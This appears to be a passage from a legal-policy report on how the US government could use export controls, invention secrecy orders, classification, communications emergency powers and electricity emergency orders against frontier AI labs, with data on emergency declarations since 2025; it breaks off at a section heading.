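In October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. The outlet headlined the interview *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) gives more of his reasoning. Michael cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of a technology. He said Anthropic had been under export controls within two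 hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model, and that Trump would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue." Michael is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, so labs had reason to take his remarks seriously.

Kessler had made a similar point to Congress in July. Trump's June order on AI asks labs to share models with the government before release and disclaims any mandatory licensing. But Kessler said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't share them.

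The Act's statement of policy, section 4811, gives the government some support. Congress listed the disruption of critical infrastructure among the dangers that export controls should address, and wanted a system flexible enough to meet new threats. It also told the president to prevent unauthorized transfers of technology to foreigners inside the United States. If a lab's model helped foreign hackers attack a power grid, and the danger remained because the lab refused to fix the model, an export control would serve these purposes.

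Other parts of section 4811 call for restraint. The government may use export controls only as far as necessary, and only after fully considering the effect on the economy. It must also weigh the effect on American technological leadership and keep the system transparent and predictable. Section 4811 also states that unilateral controls are less effective on items that are widely available abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI with such controls. A confidential letter with worldwide effect and a 90-minute deadline is hard to reconcile with most of these instructions.

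Section 4811 ends by allowing the government to use its powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" it lists. This limit is less strict than it sounds because the objectives conflict with one another, and a court would probably leave it to the president to balance them.

The list does not include making American companies cooperate with their own government. Rejecting the Pentagon's contract terms, as Anthropic did in February, does not make a lab's model more dangerous in foreign hands. If the government issued an export order because of such a rejection, the lab could bring the same free speech claim that Anthropic won in California over its supply-chain designation, and its lawyers could quote Michael's interview as evidence of the motive.

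## Can the government keep an AI invention secret or use it without permission?

The government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret, but only after someone applies for a US patent on it. It can also use a patented invention or a copyrighted work without permission and pay for it afterwards. Neither power is much use against a frontier lab that keeps its model weights and training methods secret. The ordinary classification system generally doesn't cover private research, though a separate law does cover private nuclear research.

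### How a secrecy order works

A patent application must describe an invention well enough for another expert to make it, and patent offices normally publish that description. During both world wars the US government held back applications that might help an enemy. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (35 U.S.C. §§ 181–188) made the practice permanent. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets out the procedure for a private invention:

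1. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens the application. If the commissioner for patents thinks publication "might" harm national security, he lets the Defense Department and other defense agencies inspect it.
2. If an agency concludes that disclosure "would be" harmful, it notifies the commissioner, who must then issue a secrecy order.
3. The USPTO keeps examining the application but does not publish it or grant a patent.
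4. The order lasts up to a year. The commissioner must renew it each time the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy, and there is no limit on renewals.

An order in effect during a war lasts until a year after hostilities end, and one in effect during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. The emergency President Truman declared in 1950 over Korea kept orders in effect until 1979.

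Since 1976, a president has had to specify which emergency powers he is using. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) still describes secrecy orders as lasting one year, although dozens of emergencies are in effect today and a literal reading of section 181 would make renewal unnecessary during any of them. A president who wanted to skip the annual review could declare an emergency over AI and cite that section.

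The three types of secrecy order differ greatly in severity. The table draws on two USPTO documents, *Secrecy Orders* (2022) and *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991).

| Type | Used for | What the owner may still do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unclassified technology under export control | Make, sell and discuss the invention for business, within export rules; apply for patents in certain allied countries |
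| II | Classified or classifiable information, if the owner has a Defense Department security agreement | Share it with people cleared to see classified information |
| III | Everything else, including private inventions that would be classified if the government owned them | Disclose it only with the commissioner's written consent, though many orders come with a permit that loosens this |

A lab that does classified work for the Pentagon probably has a security agreement, so it could get a Type II order. A lab without a security agreement would get a Type III order.

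**Permits and appeals.** The owner can ask the commissioner to lift the order or to permit a particular disclosure, such as a patent application abroad. The USPTO forwards the request to the defense agency for a decision. It expects only about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or permit disclosure. If the commissioner refuses to lift the order, the owner has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Act does not provide for an appeal to a court.

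**Penalties.** If the owner discloses the invention without permission, the commissioner can treat it as abandoned. The owner then loses the patent and any claim against the government based on the invention. Anyone who knows of the secrecy order and willfully discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

**Foreign filing.** Anyone who wants to apply for a foreign patent on an invention made in the United States needs a license unless six months have passed since they applied for a US patent. The US application counts as a request for the license. Someone who applies abroad without a required license can lose the right to a US patent, and doing so willfully carries the same criminal penalties as violating a secrecy order.

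### How many orders are there?

The latest detailed official figures available are for fiscal year 2024, which ended that September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the USPTO's counts:

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
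| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The last column counts "John Doe" orders, which apply to people who are neither government employees nor contractors. They made up 76 of the 674 new orders in these five years. For fiscal 2025, *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), reports 6,543 orders in force and 18 new John Doe orders.

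New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, mostly at the request of the Navy and Air Force. The figures don't show why. The government has used the Act far more heavily against private inventors in the past, imposing 506 orders on them in 1991 in fields that included software and semiconductors.

### The cryptography disputes of 1978

The disputes most relevant to AI were about cryptography, another field in which academic and commercial researchers worked on something the government wanted to control. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device he had developed with a federal research grant. The government put it under a secrecy order at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). He and his university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within months.

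Another group of inventors designed the Phasorphone, a cheap device that scrambled telephone calls to prevent eavesdropping. They received a secrecy order in 1978 and went to the press, and the NSA backed down later that year.

Neither dispute produced a court ruling on whether the orders were constitutional. In 1979, the NSA's director remarked that if the inventor had published in an academic journal instead, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order" (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). An AI researcher can still avoid an order by publishing in a journal.

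### What would an order do to an AI lab?

Labs usually protect model weights by keeping them secret, and a patent application would not normally include them. Labs either keep their training methods secret too or publish them. Some also apply for patents, but they may publish soon afterward. Google applied for a patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, in May 2017 and published the method in June, so the government would have had about three weeks to stop publication.

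A lab can publish an invention before applying for a patent, because American law gives an inventor a year after publishing to apply. Nestor argues that a patent reform weakened the Secrecy Act by making it easier to publish first. The reform took effect in 2013. But many other countries have stricter rules about earlier publication, so a company that wants patents worldwide still has good reason to apply before it publishes.

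No secrecy order on an AI invention appears to be public. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the official counts of secrecy orders don't identify the inventions. The government also keeps its current screening criteria secret, as the Federation of American Scientists' *invention secrecy 2018* (2018) notes. "Computers" was a category on the 1971 and 2009 screening lists, but the government blacked out the details of the 2009 list.

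Suppose a lab in San Francisco discovers a way to train a model with a third of the usual compute and applies for a patent. Thirty employees know the method, and ten of them are foreign nationals. The lab then receives a Type III secrecy order that doesn't include a permit.

| Action | Does the order stop it? |
|---|---|
| The lab publishes a paper on the method | Yes |
| The lab teaches the method to a new employee | Yes, unless the commissioner consents |
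| The lab applies for a patent in Japan | Yes, unless the commissioner consents |
| The 30 employees use the method to train the next model | Probably not, if nobody else learns it |
| The lab sells access to that model | Probably not, unless using the model reveals the method |
| The lab releases the model's weights | Unclear; it may depend on whether an expert could work out the method from them |
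| A competitor discovers the same method and publishes it | No, if the competitor does not know of the order |

The order would therefore keep the method from spreading but would not slow the lab much. It might help the lab commercially, since competitors could not read about the method. Withdrawing the application would probably not free the lab from the order, because the order covers the invention in any form.

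The lab would also have to keep the order secret from some of its own staff. Under the USPTO's rules, it must tell any US citizen in the country who knows the method, but it must not tell the ten foreign nationals and has to report their names to the USPTO instead. Those ten could go on discussing the method with friends at other labs, and this would not be a crime under the Act because they didn't know about the order.

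If Google DeepMind's researchers made the same discovery in London, the Act would probably not affect them, because the USPTO does not show defense agencies applications for inventions made abroad. But Britain has its own secrecy rules for patents.

### Why do few inventors get compensation?

An inventor can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for the government's use of the invention. The claim can begin once the USPTO confirms that it would grant a patent if not for the order. The agency that requested the order can settle, or it can pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can then sue for more. An inventor who doesn't first file a claim with the agency can't sue until the patent is granted, which can't happen until the government lifts the order.

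A House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real." The main difficulty is proving actual loss, because an inventor who could not show the product to anyone has no customers or sales to use as evidence. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence and sometimes ends a case. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), though, an appeals court let a physicist sue over a secret invention for evading radar, on the understanding that the trial could be closed to the public.

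In 2009, the government put a secrecy order on a married couple's invention for protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The couple, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, sued in 2014, and the government eventually paid them $63,000.

A frontier lab could prove its losses more easily than a lone inventor because it has revenue and potential licensees. But if the lab itself kept using the method, it would have less to claim.

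The Damnjanovics also argued that the order violated their freedom of speech. The court refused to consider this claim because the government had already lifted the order. Nestor points out that an inventor therefore has to bring a free speech claim while the order is in force, when secrecy makes it hardest to argue, and that the government can still end the case by lifting the order.

The lab's claim is serious because a secrecy order forbids speech in advance, and the Supreme Court presumes such restraints unconstitutional. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the government's classified history of the Vietnam War. A lab's argument would be stronger than the newspapers' in one respect, because the information never belonged to the government. But a technical method that helped an enemy build a weapon could be far more dangerous than that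 history, and a court might uphold an order limited to such a method.

### Can the government use a lab's patents and copyrights?

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the government can use any patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get an order to stop the use. The section also protects contractors who use the invention for the government with its consent. The Pentagon could therefore authorize one lab to use another's patented training method on a military model. A similar rule applies to copyrighted works, including software.

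The compensation can be much less than the owner expects. In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States*, the Navy copied a German company's 3D graphics program onto hundreds of thousands of computers but paid for only a small number of licenses. The company sued for almost $600 million, but the court awarded $154,400, largely because few people had used the program. The government can also defeat these claims by invoking the state secrets privilege. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that it did so in a suit over identification software.

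Section 1498 does not make a company hand anything over, so the government would need to have a copy of the model already. It might have one if a lab had installed its model on military computers. If the Pentagon kept using that model after its license ended, the lab could probably recover money for any infringement of its patents or copyrights, but it could not use those rights to make the Pentagon stop using the model.

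Weights may not have copyright protection at all, because American copyright covers only human authorship and an automated process produces the weights. The section does not cover trade secrets either, so a lab whose secrets the government took would have to rely on its contract or on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of just compensation.

### Can the government classify private research?

The government generally cannot classify a private AI invention. Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification since 2009, covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. A lab's work under a classified Pentagon contract can meet that test, but a method it develops with its own money does not. To fill this gap, the USPTO uses Type III secrecy orders for private inventions that would be classified if the government had a property interest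 in them.

A president could rewrite the executive order to cover privately developed AI. But classification mainly binds people who have agreed to keep secrets in return for access to them, so the revised order would probably not bind a researcher who had never made such an agreement.

The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material, whoever creates it, unless the government has declassified it. People call such information "born secret." The Act also requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing nuclear material to report it to the Energy Department within 180 days, unless a patent application already describes it. Congress has passed no such law for AI. If it did, a lab could not avoid secrecy restrictions by not applying for a patent.

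Courts have rarely tested the born-secret rule, even for nuclear weapons. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had put together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the restriction was constitutional.

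The Atomic Energy Act could still apply to a frontier lab in one situation, where its model can produce secret details of a nuclear bomb's design. The government might argue that the model's weights contain restricted nuclear data and ask a court to block their release. The lab would reply that a model able to work out those details doesn't necessarily contain a record of them, and no court appears to have considered the question. The lab might also end the dispute by removing that ability, so the government could not rely on the Act to block the release of a model it feared for other reasons.

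## Can communications and electricity emergency powers shut down or take over data centers?

A lab's data centers need network connections and electricity, and the government has emergency powers over both. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) lets the president close or take over communications facilities in a war or a threat of war. It clearly covers the cables that connect a data center to its users, but probably not the computers that train a model. The Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department issue emergency orders about electricity. Those orders might interrupt a data center's power, but they would not let the government take over its computers.

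### What section 706 allows

The U.S. Code sets out four powers with different triggers and time limits:

| Subsection | Trigger | What the president may do | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Messages | A war in which the United States is engaged | Give essential defense communications priority with any carrier | As he decides, during the war |
| (b) Obstruction | The same | Use the armed forces to stop people from obstructing communications by force or threats | During the war |
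| (c) Radio | Proclamation of war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve US neutrality | Suspend rules, close stations, remove equipment, or let a federal department use or control them | As long as he sees fit |
| (d) Wire | Proclamation of war or threat of war involving the United States | The same, for wire facilities | Until six months after the war or threat ends, unless Congress sets an earlier date |

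Under subsection (e), the president determines just compensation for the use or control of a facility. An owner who rejects the amount receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. The subsection does not mention closure, so an owner whose facility the president merely shut down would probably have to claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

Subsection (f) largely preserves state taxes and police regulations. Subsection (g) stops the president from making rules that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could not lawfully make itself. Under subsection (h), willful disobedience carries up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years for someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

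### The 1918 takeover of the telephone lines

President Woodrow Wilson took over the country's telephone and telegraph systems in the summer of 1918 under a joint resolution of Congress. Postmaster General Albert Burleson ran them for a year. The Navy already controlled radio stations under a 1912 law.

Courts gave Wilson great freedom. When South Dakota objected to Burleson's telephone rates, the Supreme Court ruled for the government in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919). It held that judges could not review a claim of "mere excess or abuse of discretion." In another case, a trial judge held that the president could use undersea cables without explaining his purposes. The Supreme Court later set that ruling aside because the government had returned the cables.

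These cases would help a president whose reasons for seizing a network looked weak. They would help less if he seized a data center, because *Dakota Central* distinguished abusing a power from not having it. Nobody disputed in 1918 that the law covered telephone lines, but a lab would argue that section 706 does not cover its computers at all.

The 1918 power lapsed after the war, as a committee reported when Congress was considering a replacement. Congress added the wire power to section 706 in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

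### Is a data center a facility for wire communication?

The U.S. Code (1994) defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, including facilities and services "incidental to such transmission," such as receiving and forwarding messages. How well this definition fits a data center depends on what the equipment does.

**Network equipment.** Fiber cables and the routers and switches that send traffic along them easily fit the definition. A president who had proclaimed a threat of war could probably order a network company to disconnect a data center.

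**Cloud services.** A cloud company that carries email and video calls has facilities for receiving and forwarding messages, so the government could reasonably argue that its communications emergency powers cover the servers involved. The argument is weaker for servers in the same building that handle a customer's accounting.

**AI interfaces.** A chatbot receives and sends writing by cable. But the definition is about what happens between the two ends of an exchange, and the model is one of those ends, like a person answering a telephone. The definition therefore more plausibly covers the system that delivers the answers than the model that produces them.

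The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange signals over cables, so under a very literal reading, the whole cluster could count as a communications facility. That reading would also cover almost any office's computer network. A court would probably ask for clearer authorization from Congress, especially since this reading would let the president remove the chips under subsection (d).

The radio power has looser triggers, but it is poorly suited to controlling data centers. Most data centers use fiber, and subsection (c) lets the president close only radio stations and certain devices that could help an enemy navigate. He could close mobile phone towers, which would cut many people off from AI services and nearly everything else online.

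The priority power covers only a "carrier." JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) takes this to mean mobile and wireline phone companies. The FCC has repeatedly tried to treat internet providers as carriers too, but a federal appeals court rejected its latest attempt in January 2025. Matthew Conaty, who has worked for the FCC, warns in *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law) that a president could still use this power to slow down data centers behind platforms he considered hostile. He adds that neither the statute nor the courts have clearly defined "the continuance of a war," and that cyberattacks make it harder to tell when a war is under way.

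### The "kill switch" dispute

Politicians and lawyers argued about section 706 and the internet between 2009 and 2012, while Congress considered several cybersecurity bills. Opderbeck recounts in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* that critics said the first bill would give the president an internet "kill switch." Senator Joseph Lieberman, a sponsor of a 2010 bill, replied in a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that "the President already has that authority" under section 706. An Obama administration official also pointed to section 706 as an existing emergency power, according to Lawfare.

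In its report on Lieberman's bill, the Senate committee said that under existing law a president could take over wire communications and "shut a network down." But it was unsure whether he could order a narrower action, such as blocking one malicious program, or give orders to a company outside the communications sector. A frontier lab could cite the doubt about companies outside the sector. The report is not strong evidence for either side, though, because the bill's supporters wanted existing law to look broad enough that their bill seemed modest, but incomplete enough that it seemed necessary.

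Lawyers still have not settled the question. Opderbeck thinks section 706 might contain a hidden kill switch and wants Congress to define the section's limits. Laura West disagrees with scholars who assume it does, and argues that existing law is "wholly inadequate" for isolating or shutting down computers during a massive cyberattack.

Two bills to limit the government's power to shut down communications did not become law. One, from 2011, would have expressly denied the president an internet kill switch, according to Converge Digest's *U.S. Senate's Cybersecurity Bill Prohibits Internet Kill Switch* (2011). The other, a later proposal described in Rep. Eshoo's office's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, would have involved Congress in any shutdown longer than 48 hours and required the government to compensate providers and their customers.

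No president appears to have used section 706 on the internet. Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the FCC, said that it "has not been directly applied to the internet," according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. President Franklin Roosevelt used the section for radio stations and priority messages in December 1941. No court has had to decide how it applies to computer networks.

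### Emergency electricity orders

The Energy Department, by contrast, often uses its emergency power over electricity. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act (16 U.S.C. § 824a(c)) lets it order the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity and temporary connections between facilities. It can issue these orders during a war, or when it finds that an emergency exists because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of power, fuel or equipment, or "other causes."

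The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events that led to emergency electricity orders between 2000 and October 1, 2026, 23 of them involving weather. One order in 2023 lasted four hours on each of two days. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last only 90 days, but the Department of Energy can renew it.

In May 2025, the Department of Energy began using section 202(c) to keep old power plants from closing. Grid operators do not appear to have requested this. Trump had declared a national energy emergency that January, but section 202(c) does not require such a declaration. The table combines the Congressional Research Service's account with the department's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

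| Plant | Fuel | First order | Latest order ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell, Michigan | Coal | May 23, 2025 | February 12, 2027 |
| Eddystone units 3 and 4, Pennsylvania | Gas and oil | May 30, 2025 | February 18, 2027 |
| Centralia unit 2, Washington | Coal | December 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 |
| Schahfer units 17 and 18, Indiana | Coal | December 23, 2025 | December 18, 2026 |
| Culley unit 2, Indiana | Coal | December 23, 2025 | December 18, 2026 |
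| Craig unit 1, Colorado | Coal | December 30, 2025 | December 25, 2026 |
| Stanton unit 1, Florida | Coal | June 4, 2026 | February 28, 2027 |

If the latest order for the Campbell plant runs its full term, the plant will have spent almost 21 months under emergency orders. That would match the longest earlier case the Congressional Research Service found, in which orders kept two coal units in Virginia available from 2017 to 2019 while a company built a transmission line.

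Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for them on September 11 and canceled the order. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plant's closure after finding that its replacements would supply enough power. The court held that section 202(c) applies only when inadequate supply creates a risk of substantial harm, and that risk calls for immediate action by the department "in particular, as opposed to by the states." The court wrote that the department's broader reading "invites frequent federal interventions," as quoted by Howland (2026) in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*.

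Despite the ruling, the department has since renewed its orders for all seven plants, starting with Centralia on the day of the decision. It issued a seventh order for Campbell on November 13, and the plant's owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, according to Walton (2026) in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. A group of states led by West Virginia asked the full court to reconsider, Law360 reported in *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. Howland (2026) reported on December 8 that the department's own attempt to overturn the ruling had failed, in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*.

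In their *Petition for Review* (2026), Tri-State and Platte River, two owners of the Craig plant, also asked the D.C. Circuit to review the order for their plant.

### Could the department cut or guarantee a data center's power?

The Department of Energy has already issued orders about data centers' backup generators. Before a winter storm in January 2026, it let grid operators in Texas and elsewhere direct these generators to run as a last resort, around the point when the operators would otherwise start cutting off customers' power. *Order No. 202-26-07* directs both the utility Duke Energy and the "backup generation resources" themselves to comply, so such an order can bind a data center's owner directly. It is unclear how much the generators ran.

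An order to cut off a data center would go further. Section 202(c) does not mention reducing anyone's consumption. The department could argue that the power to direct "delivery" lets it send scarce electricity to hospitals instead of a training cluster. The Congressional Research Service found no order since 2000 that required even a power plant to cut output, so an order against a customer would be new. After the Michigan ruling, the department would also have to explain why the state or the grid operator could not handle the shortage. Grid operators can already have customers disconnected when supply runs short, and a 2025 Texas law makes newly connected large users easier to cut off.

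The government would have a stronger argument if the data center had its own power plant. Section 202(c) covers "generation" and "delivery", so in a severe shortage the department might order that plant to send its electricity to the grid. The lab would then lose power even though nobody had ordered it to stop computing. But without a shortage, the department could not properly use the section to stop a training run it considered dangerous.

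Guaranteeing power is closer to what the department has been doing. In July 2025 it predicted that American electricity demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, with data centers accounting for about half of the growth. In a real shortage, it could order a plant to stay available, which would benefit a nearby data center. But it would struggle to justify an order reserving power for a lab's planned expansion, because demand that a lab has planned for years is hard to call a "sudden increase," and under the department's own rules utilities are supposed to solve long-term problems themselves.

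### Grid security orders

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act (16 U.S.C. § 824o-1), which Congress added in 2015, lets the Secretary of Energy order whatever emergency measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical parts of the grid, without notice or a hearing. The president must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. Such an emergency is a cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack that is under way or imminent and seriously threatens that reliability. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it if the president confirms in writing that the emergency continues or the measures are still needed.

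These orders can apply to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. A large data center connected directly to high-voltage lines is arguably a user, which makes section 215A a better basis than section 202(c) for ordering one to disconnect from the grid. If hackers were using a model in that data center to attack the grid, the secretary might argue that switching off the model was a necessary measure. No president appears to have declared a grid security emergency, so nobody has tested that argument.

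Section 215A could also help a lab keep its electricity. The secretary can designate facilities that are critical to national defense and vulnerable to a loss of outside electricity, and emergency orders can protect the equipment that supplies them. A data center running military AI might qualify.

### A training cluster that draws 1 gigawatt

Suppose a lab is training its next model in an Ohio data center that draws 1,000 megawatts from the grid. A cloud company owns the building and has backup generators that can supply 300 megawatts. The lab also serves customers from a 200-megawatt site in Texas and a 100-megawatt site in Norway. PJM, the grid operator for Ohio and all or part of 12 other states, runs short of power during a heat wave.

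| Order | Who would receive it | Effect on the Ohio cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 202(c): run backup generators | PJM and the cloud company | Generators supply 300 megawatts and the grid 700; training continues |
| 202(c): deliver the power elsewhere (untested) | PJM and the local utility | At most 300 megawatts remain, from the generators |
| 215A: disconnect from the grid (requires an attack or solar storm, not just a heat wave) | PJM, the utility or the cloud company | The same, for up to 15 days at a time |
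| 706(d): close the network links (requires war or a threat of war) | Network companies | Training can continue inside the building, but nobody outside can reach it |
| 706(d): close the whole data center (doubtful) | The cloud company | Everything stops |

The lab might not receive any of these orders itself and could instead learn of one from its landlord. If the lab saves its progress every half hour, a sudden power cut would erase at most half an hour of training, which uses about 500 megawatt-hours of electricity.

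The Texas site would stay on, because most of Texas has a separate grid that an order to PJM would not affect. If the lab had a recent copy of the unfinished model there, it could continue training at roughly a fifth of the speed, assuming similar chips. Thirty days of remaining work would then take about 150 days, and the lab would have to stop using the site to serve customers during that time.

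A president who had proclaimed a threat of war could close network links in Texas and Ohio, but could not use section 706 or the electricity laws to close the site in Norway. If the model weights were already in Norway, the lab could keep serving foreign customers, though sending a new copy from Ohio would be an export.

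## How widely has the second Trump administration used emergency statutes since 2025?

President Trump declared at least 12 national emergencies between January 20, 2025 and the end of August 2026, about four times the usual rate since 1981. None was aimed at American AI companies. Over the same period, his administration used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to fund mining and energy production. It also bought shares in about 40 companies, none of which appears to be a frontier AI lab.

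### How many emergencies?

The Brennan Center's running list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), contained 91 emergencies as of June 24, 2026, going back to 1979. Trump declared 11 of them after returning to office, or 12 percent of the total in about 3 percent of the period covered. He declared another on August 26, over foreign threats to the high-voltage power system (Federal Register, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*).

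| Date | Subject | Under IEEPA? | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Energy supply | No | Faster permits, support for fossil fuels and minerals |
| January 20, 2025 | Southern border | No | Military deployment |
| January 20, 2025 | Drug cartels and similar groups | Yes | Terrorist designations and sanctions |
| February 1, 2025 (three emergencies) | Illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China | Yes | Tariffs |
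| February 6, 2025 | International Criminal Court | Yes | Sanctions |
| April 2, 2025 | Trade deficit | Yes | Tariffs |
| July 30, 2025 | Brazil's government | Yes | Tariffs |
| January 9, 2026 | Venezuelan oil revenue | Yes | Control of the revenue |
| January 29, 2026 | Cuba's government | Yes | Sanctions |
| August 26, 2026 | High-voltage power system | Yes | Protection against foreign threats |

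Between January 1981 and January 2025, presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, according to a New York Times analysis reprinted by The Spokesman-Review (2025). In his second term, Trump declared 12 in 19 months. He declared three of those on one day for much the same tariff policy, but even if they count as one, his rate was more than three times the earlier average.

Most of the 12 emergencies rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which presidents have long used for sanctions. At least five supported the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026. The ruling did not end the emergencies, and Trump renewed the one over the trade deficit a month later.

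The sharper break with earlier practice is in emergencies that don't rely on IEEPA. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts only five such emergencies before 2019, all declared after sudden events such as the attacks of September 11, 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. Trump departed from that pattern in 2019, when he declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had not fully funded. He declared two more on his first day back in office in 2025.

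*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) uses a wider measure, counting executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency" and do not rely on IEEPA. In one year, Trump issued roughly as many of these as any other president since 2000 did in four or eight years. The pace was close to that of early 2020, when the pandemic began. The measure is rough because it depends on a document's wording and leaves out what agencies do on their own. Diamond's employer, an environmental law center, compiled the data and opposes many of the policies involved.

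Neither measure captures much of what the government has done to AI companies, because the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and the June 2026 export order didn't depend on a declared emergency.

### The energy emergency

In Executive Order 14156, signed on January 20, 2025, Trump declared that inadequate energy production and infrastructure were an "unusual and extraordinary threat." He told the Army Corps of Engineers to use emergency permitting procedures to speed up energy projects. A group of states sued that May, arguing that the order let agencies cut short the environmental reviews that Congress requires.

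Agencies have since relied on the emergency to shorten reviews for energy and mineral projects, keep coal plants from retiring and attack state environmental laws, according to Diamond. Trump added minerals to the emergency in March 2025, renewed it in January 2026 without giving any further reasons, and added coal power in February 2026.

Diamond argues that the administration was not responding to a real shortage, because it was blocking wind and solar projects at the same time. Its hostility contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind capacity in 2025. A desire for power plants that run in any weather could explain why the administration prefers coal and gas, but not why it would reject so much other electricity during a shortage.

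In declaring the later emergency over the power system, the administration reasoned that data centers, AI and defense production had made the grid more important, so a successful attack would do more damage, according to King & Spalding's *President Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk‑Power System* (2026). The order treats AI as a reason to protect the grid from foreigners, not as a threat.

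### How Title III of the DPA works

Title III of the DPA lets the government pay a company to produce more. Unlike a rated order under Title I, it requires the company's agreement. The Congressional Research Service describes three main kinds of help:

- **Loan guarantees (section 301)** for companies whose production or services are necessary for national defense.
- **Loans (section 302)** to expand capacity, develop technological processes or produce essential materials.
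- **Purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies (section 303)**, which can assure a producer of a buyer before it builds anything.

These terms could cover an AI company. A loan for a new data center would expand capacity, and a loan for research into training methods could count as developing a technological process. The government would still have to connect the project to national defense.

Section 303 has the strictest conditions. Normally it works like this:

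1. The president personally determines that the item is essential to national defense and that industry would not supply it in time without help.
2. The government notifies the responsible committees of Congress of the shortfall it wants to correct.
3. If the help for one shortfall would exceed $50 million in total, Congress must pass an act to allow it.

The president can waive these requirements during a national emergency, or if he determines that the government must act to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. On April 20, 2026, Trump signed five determinations under section 303 to support energy production, including natural gas pipelines and storage, and used the waiver in each. President Biden had used the waiver in February 2023 for certain supply chains.

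Diamond thinks a waiver based on an emergency leaves a court with almost nothing to review, because the only test is whether the president has declared an emergency. The text does not require the emergency to be related to the product, so a president might try to use the energy emergency to fund AI chips, though the National Emergencies Act would require him to specify that he was using the waiver.

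He would also need money from Congress, which has provided at least $13.1 billion for the DPA since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion in one pandemic relief law. For fiscal 2027 alone, the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion. The request included $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

Trump's March 2025 order on minerals also used Title III, aiming to increase domestic production as much as possible. Earlier presidents had also used the DPA for general economic policy. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidize industries they favor. Biden, for example, used Title III for clean energy technology, over the objections of some members of Congress.

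### From subsidies to shares

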